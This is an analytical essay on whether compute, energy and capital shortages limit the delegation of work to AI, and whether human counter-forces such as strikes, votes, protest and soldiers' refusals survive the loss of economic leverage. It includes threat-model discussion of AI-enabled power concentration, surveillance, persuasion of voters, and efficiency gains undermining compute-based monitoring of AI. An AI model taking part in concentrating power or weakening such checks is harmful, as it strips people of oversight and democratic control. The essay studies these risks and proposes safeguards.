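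Suppose AI becomes able to do much of a junior accountant's work. If starting salaries fall by 20% and companies hire about as many juniors as before, lower wages are probably protecting jobs. If salaries stay the same and hiring halves, companies are replacing people without first finding out whether they would work for less.

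## Whether energy, computing power and capital limit delegation

An employer choosing between a person and AI compares the person's wage with the price of computing. Flight predicts that rising demand will push up the price of computing until AI is no longer cheaper than people for some tasks. This would be a case of limits to growth, caused by shortages of chips and electricity.

But high prices also give companies a reason to remove the shortage:

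delegation → (+) price of computing → (+) spending on chips and better software → (+) work done per dollar → (+) delegation

This loop is reinforcing. It may take years to act when factories or power lines are in short supply, but only months when better software is enough to relieve the shortage.

### When AI costs more than a person

AI companies mostly charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of a word. AI is cheaper than a person when:

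tokens written × price per token + cost of checking < hours a person needs × cost per hour

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Epoch calculates that, at May 2026 prices, this buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model. That works out at $60 and $12 per million output tokens, including the cost of the text the models read.

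Suppose a legal assistant who costs $50 an hour needs three hours to compare a supplier's contract with the company's standard terms. An AI agent writes 500,000 tokens to do the same job, mostly notes to itself, and a person at the same rate spends half an hour checking the result. (Only the token prices are real.)

| Price per million tokens | Computing | Computing plus checking | Saving compared with the assistant's $150 |
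|---|---|---|---|
| $12 (Kimi K2.6) | $6 | $31 | $119 |
| $60 (Claude Opus 4.7) | $30 | $55 | $95 |
| $120 (Kimi at ten times the price) | $60 | $85 | $65 |
| $250 (break-even) | $125 | $150 | None |
| $600 (Opus at ten times the price) | $300 | $325 | None; AI costs $175 more |

The price of Opus would have to rise just over fourfold to match the cost of the human assistant. Even after a tenfold rise, the company could save money by switching to Kimi, if Kimi could do the work well enough. A shortage might therefore lead companies to use weaker models before they went back to using people.

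Tasks that need a lot of computing reach the limit sooner. If the agent had to write 3 million tokens, Opus would cost $180 before anyone checked its work, so the assistant would already be cheaper.

### Chips, electricity and finance in 2026

Demand for computing seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that people use grows about tenfold. If both trends continued for a year, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple, and prices or efficiency would have to rise to close the gap.

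The shortage should affect long tasks first. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6 on short requests. They could produce only 500 million a second if each request came with 128,000 tokens of material, as it might for an agent working on a large program. Epoch estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so the shortage could be years away or already here.

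Chip supply may also be about to grow more slowly. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a post that its author limited to two hours of writing, attributes the leading AI companies' threefold yearly growth in computing power to three factors:

- better chips (1.4-fold)
- new factories (1.2-fold)
- factories switching from other devices to AI chips (1.8-fold)

The switch can't continue for long, because AI's share of one advanced manufacturing process is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, leaving little more to switch. Without it, the other two factors would produce growth of only about 1.7-fold a year. A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits will also restrict new factories until at least 2030.

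Electricity shortages are more local than global. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and that use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The agency expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) describes a forecast of faster growth, from 447 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 565 in 2026, though its lower figure for 2025 suggests that the forecast counts data centres differently.

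Getting this electricity to a new data centre can take years. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks. Some US developers plan to avoid the wait by burning gas on site, but they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Turbines are also scarce, and orders for them rose by 70% in 2025.

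Many of these projects may never open. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects with on-site gas power. Microsoft paused $1 billion of planned data centres in Ohio in April 2025, and voters have since blocked others. Investment has surged since the IEA made its 2025 forecast for 2030, but its current forecast is still close to that one because the agency thinks bottlenecks have made much faster growth less likely. Physical limits therefore seem to be holding growth near its earlier path, which was already steep.

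The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by 75% in 2026, to at least $700 billion. Five of them now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Even these companies can no longer pay for data centres entirely out of their own funds, so construction increasingly depends on lenders and investors.

### More work from the same chips

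Better software and hardware let companies delegate more work without using more electricity. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. It expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. If both trends held, AI could do about 12 times as many of the same tasks each year as it did the year before.

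But the tasks are changing. Agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. If a company replaced a simple query with an agent that needed 1,000 times the energy, it would cancel out three years of tenfold annual gains in energy efficiency.

Training new models also takes less computing than it used to. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in AI capabilities has come mostly from better methods rather than more hardware. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since developers might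 soon be able to build dangerous systems on smaller ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast AI methods improve. It combines results from 38 tests into a single capability score, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises when a developer uses more computing power with the same method. The best models' score rose by about 0.55 points a year, of which better methods explained about 0.3. The paper estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold a year.

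At that rate, effective computing power would grow 36-fold (6 × 6) in two years, even without new hardware. Developers could then use today's chips to train a model that would need 36 times as much computing with today's methods. The result is very sensitive to the yearly rate.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly gain | Gain after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, lowest | 1-fold (no gain) | 1-fold |
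| Patel and Han, small models | About 1.9-fold | About 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, highest | 50-fold | 2,500-fold |

The low figure for small models comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. However, their largest models used only 10¹⁹ operations, and some improvements work better in larger models.

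Some algorithmic improvements may help large training runs more than small ones, and companies would miss the larger gains if the supply of chips stopped growing and they couldn't expand their runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. He thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do. Ho and colleagues assume that gains are the same at every scale because they lack the data to check.

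The 36-fold figure also assumes that researchers would keep finding improvements at the same pace with no extra chips for experiments. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so their pace would probably slow. Finally, the figure is about training, while delegation depends mostly on the cost of running a model.

That cost has been falling even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score on a set of tests has fallen 13-fold a year. If this continued, it would take about 11 months to cancel out a tenfold price rise. Scores on maths and science tests are only a rough guide to office work, but even much smaller gains could outweigh most shortages.

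Shortages of raw materials have often ended in a similar way. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive within a decade, and lost. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast post, this is probably not a good guide to AI, because chipmakers can't increase production as easily as mining companies can. The post adds that Ehrlich would have won in some other decades.

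### Important decisions need little computing

Limiting how much work AI does doesn't limit how much authority it has. Suppose a government employs a million clerks at $60,000 a year each, and AI would need a million tokens a day to do one clerk's job. At $60 per million tokens and 250 working days a year, AI could do all the clerks' work for $15 billion a year, compared with $60 billion in salaries. If tokens became ten times as expensive, AI would cost $150 billion a year, and the clerks would keep their jobs.

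Suppose the same government has AI make its 1,000 most important decisions each year, using 10 million tokens for each. At the higher price this would cost $6 million, a tiny share of a national budget. People would still do nearly all the work, but AI would set the budget, choose the judges and decide military strategy.

Buyers with the most valuable uses tend to get scarce computing power first. Epoch AI says that in a shortage, companies might reserve the largest models for their most productive work, such as programming, while everyday users move to smaller ones. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, expensive computing will price out uses such as low-quality short videos. Neither source discusses political decisions, but a government or large company could easily outbid most other users for the small amount of computing power these decisions need.

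Scarcity could also concentrate power in fewer AI companies. Suppose the best model costs $10 to license for a task and a weaker one costs $5, and each also needs $1 of computing. The best model is then 83% more expensive ($11 against $6). If the price of computing rises to $20, the best model is only 20% more expensive ($30 against $25), so more customers will choose it. New competitors would also struggle to afford the chips they need to catch up.

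The clerks would keep some leverage, since the government would still need their work and taxes. But a chip shortage protects that leverage only while the shortage lasts, and it gives people no say over the 1,000 decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate computing power. To learn how much authority AI has, the public would also need to know which decisions customers use it for.

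### If investment collapsed

A financial crash could slow the growth of AI more abruptly than a shortage of chips. The IEA warns that the pace of construction depends on investors' mood and on the returns they expect. Those expectations are part of a reinforcing loop:

delegation → (+) AI revenue → (+) investment → (+) computing supply → (+) delegation

In a crash, the loop runs in reverse, as disappointing revenue reduces investment, which then reduces computing power and delegation. But a crash can't be relied on to limit delegation, because it is most likely when companies are delegating less than investors had hoped. If companies were replacing people quickly and profitably, investors would have good reason to keep funding AI.

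Investors can also build too much while use is still growing, as they did with railways. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines Parliament authorised. Yet Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, nearly three times as many as in 1844.

The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s left behind cheap capacity because companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. One of these companies, Global Crossing, listed assets of about $22 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002, and a new owner later paid $250 million for 61.5% of it. Shareholders lost almost everything, but the cables still worked, and internet businesses could send data for much less.

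The chips left over from a crash in AI would soon be outdated. If chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year, a five-year-old chip will do about a fifth as much as a new one. The buildings, power stations, grid connections and models that companies had already trained would last much longer.

A crash might make AI cheaper to use for the first few years, because owners who had already bought their chips would earn more by renting them out at slightly above running costs than by leaving them idle. Work on more capable models would slow as the money ran out, but employers could delegate more to existing models, and a recession might give them more reason to cut staff. A crash would give people the most extra time to respond if existing models were still too weak to replace many workers.

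### Prices that would show the limit binding

In 2026 the price of renting chips rose while the price of tokens fell, as Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes a shortage in the spring, when the rent for a Blackwell chip rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months and several AI companies tightened their usage limits. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent for one type of Blackwell chip at $9.52, though this figure may not measure the same thing as The Decoder's.

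Tokens became cheaper over the same autumn. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price fell by 39% in a month, so spending rose by only 8% even though paid use rose by 79%.

The rent for computing power and the price of AI agents' work can diverge partly because each chip does more work than before. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore did about 1.8 times as much, so its rent could have risen by nearly 80% without making the agents' work more expensive.

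Customers may also have switched to cheaper models. If a company buys half its tokens at $60 per million and half at $12, it pays an average of $36. If it then buys a tenth at $60 and the rest at $12, the average falls to about $17, although neither price has changed. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks a blended token price every day, so it could be hard to interpret.

Rising chip rents alone don't show that computing power is limiting delegation, because they could also mean that AI has become more useful. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a chip able to do a software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the going rate. At that rent, companies would save nothing by replacing another engineer, but they might have replaced a great many before rents rose that high.

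A better test would compare the full cost of using AI to do a fixed task to a fixed standard with what a person would charge. In the contract example, the work costs $55 with Opus and $150 with the assistant. If the cost of using the cheapest model that could do the job properly rose towards $150 over several quarters, and companies began hiring legal assistants again, the limit would be binding for that task. Roodman and Bye's figures suggest that such costs are still falling fast.

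## Whether counter-forces survive the loss of human leverage

Most counter-forces depend on something people have, such as labour or votes, that AI could make less valuable. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these forces to weaken together. Nobody can test this prediction directly yet, but some governments have managed without their citizens' taxes, and some groups that stopped being useful have kept their rights.

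### What each counter-force needs

| Counter-force | What people need | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and union contracts | Labour that employers can't easily replace | AI does the strikers' work |
| Votes for limits on AI | Votes, and officials who carry out the result | AI changes voters' minds or replaces the officials |
| Protest | Freedom to gather, and police who might refuse orders | Surveillance identifies organisers, and machines replace police |
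| Lawsuits and insurance costs | Access to courts, and harm they can prove | AI makes fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to trace |
| Rehiring after AI failures | Skills they have kept up | Junior jobs disappear, so fewer people learn the work |
| Preference for human work | Money to spend | Wages fall |
| Falling wages | The ability to live on what AI costs | AI becomes cheaper than food and rent |
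| Shortages of energy, chips and capital | Nothing | Replacing people has no effect, though better software can ease the shortage |

Physical limits are the clearest example of a counter-force that doesn't depend on people. Liability is the next clearest. A company that loses money through another company's faulty AI can sue even if neither has any employees, though such lawsuits protect companies, not necessarily people.

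Several rows in the table also depend on voting. Elected governments write the laws that let people strike, sue and protest, so the counter-forces would be much weaker overall if votes stopped having an effect.

### Governments that live on oil

If governments listen to their citizens because they need them, oil states, which need little tax from them, should be less democratic than other states.

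In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how much its oil exports affected the score five years later, allowing for income, religion and the country's earlier score. Oil exports on the scale of Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Food exports didn't lower it. This fits the theory, because farming needs many workers and governments collect less of the money it earns.

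Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. Oil states might therefore be undemocratic for older reasons, such as their colonial history.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection with data going back to 1800. They also compared countries with their own past and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered politically.

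Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data. They point out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so an effect couldn't have shown up in more than half of the period. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers.

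They attribute this to foreign companies keeping most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized control of the industry. Receiving the oil money therefore seems to matter more than having the oil. If this carries over to AI, a country that buys foreign AI with taxes on its workers would still need those workers. The risk would grow once taxes on AI paid for most of what the government does.

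The evidence since then mostly supports an effect on dictatorships. Ross (*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, 2015) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil reduces democracy, but O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent (*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*) find no robust long-run effect. Schmoll and Swenson (*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*) say researchers still haven't agreed that a general curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

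An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, which Ross also describes, suggests that untaxed citizens demand less. A "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor public officials more, but a "windfall" treatment didn't. So a government that stopped taxing people might face less pressure from them and also have less reason to give in to it.

### Democracies that were there before the oil

Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it still is one. Ross saw no damage to democracy from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. His model predicts that an extra $10 billion a year in oil exports would lower the democracy score of a poor country of 20 million people by 0.93 points. The score of a country of the same size with ten times the income per person would fall by only 0.16 points.

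Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, also find that windfalls have no effect on the political system in democracies. In the more recent case of Guyana, Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that an enormous oil discovery hasn't fundamentally changed the country's politics.

But a country can keep its elections while voters lose some control over politicians, which looks more like relative disempowerment than a coup. Ross reviews seven studies of regions and towns, including places in Brazil, India and the United States. In all seven, windfalls helped local officials stay in office longer. In Brazil, a 10% rise in money from the federal government was associated with an increase of 10 to 12 percentage points in the corruption that auditors found.

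Norway is also an incomplete test because its government gets roughly 30% of its revenue from oil and still needs taxpayers for most of the rest. Its example is encouraging for cases where people lose some of their leverage, but not for cases where they lose all of it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil comparison to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people mainly because those people make them money or can threaten their power. AI that does all the work would remove the first reason and weaken the second. They expect the effect to be stronger than oil's, because oil runs out and takes people to extract, transport and guard.

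Drago and Laine's most useful evidence is a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two dictatorships with similar resource income, about $8,000 per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president controls the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, people can gain a great deal even when they are not useful to their rulers, as long as they can credibly threaten to revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

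*The Intelligence Curse* drew several objections from readers when it was posted on LessWrong. One argued that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for anyone to credit Norway's success to its institutions. Another thought the economic pressure was too weak and slow to be the main danger, and worried more about coups, propaganda and lobbying. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, but agreed that propaganda is a different problem, which their essays mention only in passing. Economic leverage is therefore one protection among several, and a country might lose the others first.

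Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar collapse of democratic institutions but calls it a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. The oil research fits that more cautious description better, at least for established democracies.

### Whether rights outlast the usefulness that won them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21, some younger men who had served, and many women over 30. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass army, so usefulness in war can't be the only route to the vote.

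Voting rights survived the end of conscription in both Britain and the United States. Britain ended conscription in 1920 and gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928. In the United States, supporters of a lower voting age argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The country lowered the age to 18 in 1971 and ended the draft two years later, but 18-year-olds have kept the vote.

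High taxes on the rich were less durable. The top rate of US income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, when the government was asking ordinary people to fight. By 1925 it had fallen to 25%. Congress can change a tax rate with an ordinary majority, whereas repealing a constitutional amendment takes two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states.

Pensioners show that people can keep political power without working. In 2024 the British government withdrew winter fuel payments from about 10 million pensioners. Less than a year later, after a public outcry, it restored the payments for most of them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, which gives them influence whether or not the economy needs their labor. They may also benefit from a sense that they earned their pensions, and people who had never had a job couldn't rely on that.

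Louisiana is the most worrying case. After the state adopted literacy and property tests in 1898, the number of Black voters on its rolls fell from about 130,000 to 1,342 by 1904. Black men lost the vote even though landowners still needed their labor and the US Constitution had protected their right to vote since 1870. The constitutional text had not changed, but the federal government had stopped enforcing it.

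Rights can survive for decades after the need that helped create them has passed, but only if somebody enforces them. The claim that rights depend on usefulness is therefore too simple.

### Soldiers who refuse

The people who enforce rights can also refuse orders to suppress them. In February 1986, after a disputed election in the Philippines, part of the army turned against President Ferdinand Marcos. Huge crowds gathered to protect the rebels, troops sent against them refused to fire, and Marcos fled within days.

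Bahrain's rulers were less exposed to this in 2011. Their security forces included many foreign recruits, who had few ties to the protesters, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support them. The government cleared the main protest camp and stayed in power. The two countries differ in many other ways, but Bahrain's case suggests that a government is better able to survive protests when its security forces aren't drawn from the protesting population.

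AI could extend that advantage. Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks on a government that relies on human forces. It can't treat the population those forces come from too badly, and soldiers can disobey, individually or as whole units. Automated forces would weaken both checks.

Suppose a ruler orders ten units to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 65%, and one refusal may encourage others. If a single AI system with the same 10% chance of refusing controls all ten, the chance of any refusal is 10%. Engineers could build a system that refused unlawful orders more reliably than soldiers do, but people would then have to trust whoever could alter it.

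### Watching and persuading the public

Governments don't need robot soldiers to weaken protest. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, notes that facial recognition lets authorities make use of far more video than people could watch, and that states can use such tools to identify protesters. Fear of being identified could keep people at home:

delegation → (+) surveillance → (−) protest → (+) rules on AI use → (−) delegation

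This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing. It could begin early, because police can buy cameras and software long before AI can do most jobs.

Persuasion could weaken the backlash by changing voters' opinions, without restricting anyone's rights. Bales reported in early 2025 that AI-written text was roughly as persuasive as human writing, and that disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on elections up to that point. AI has become much more capable since then, so its writing may well be more persuasive now.

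Close votes are the easiest to overturn by persuasion. If 55% of voters support a limit on AI and one supporter in ten changes sides, support falls to 49.5% and the limit fails. If 70% support it, losing one in ten still leaves 63%. Broad majorities, like those against data centres in many local votes in 2026, are therefore much harder to overturn.

People campaigning for limits on AI can use it too. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, those who hoped computing would help democracy seemed to have the stronger case for its first half-century. Whether they still do depends partly on who controls the systems that voters consult. A company that controlled such a system and opposed a new rule could influence the answers millions of people receive, while its opponents would have to reach those people some other way.

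### What people could secure in advance

Strikes and the option of bringing experienced workers back will probably fade first, one occupation at a time, in jobs that AI can do. Consumer spending should last somewhat longer because people have savings, pensions and benefits. Lawsuits can continue for as long as courts are open to ordinary people, but they will become a weaker counter-force as AI becomes more reliable.

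Votes and the chance that soldiers will refuse orders could last longest, since both can remain after millions of people lose their jobs. But that order isn't guaranteed, because a government that wanted to automate senior officials and police officers first might find it fairly cheap, as there are far fewer of them than office workers.

While people still have leverage, they can use it to obtain protections that don't depend on their being useful, such as a guaranteed income. In 1976 Alaskans wrote an oil fund into their state constitution, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from it, whether or not they work. But the constitution protects the fund's capital, not the dividend. In 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's highest court let the cut stand. A fund for sharing the profits of AI would be safer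 if people owned their shares of it outright.

Humayoon divides the decline in the Futurium map into six stages and urges governments to build up such a fund early. By the fifth stage, only large programmes with money already set aside could change the outcome.

People could also secure new ways to take part in government. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot and wouldn't need money or a job to take part. California has a state-run programme of public deliberation, and Harvard's Ash Center reports that a new law is meant to make it last. But an advisory assembly is easy to ignore, so assemblies would need the power to block certain decisions.

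Reserving some offices for people would protect the vote itself. A constitution could require that judges, election officials and military commanders be human, and give each the right to refuse an unlawful order. Louisiana's history suggests dividing enforcement among several institutions, so that no single government can end the protection by doing nothing.

Protections like these might keep the brake in the worked model strong enough to stop delegation. But because they are hard to repeal, mistakes in them are hard to correct. If a constitution reserved medical diagnosis for doctors and AI became much better at it, patients would die because of the rule, whereas few people would die because a country kept human judges. It therefore makes more sense to entrench a few powers over government than thousands of jobs.
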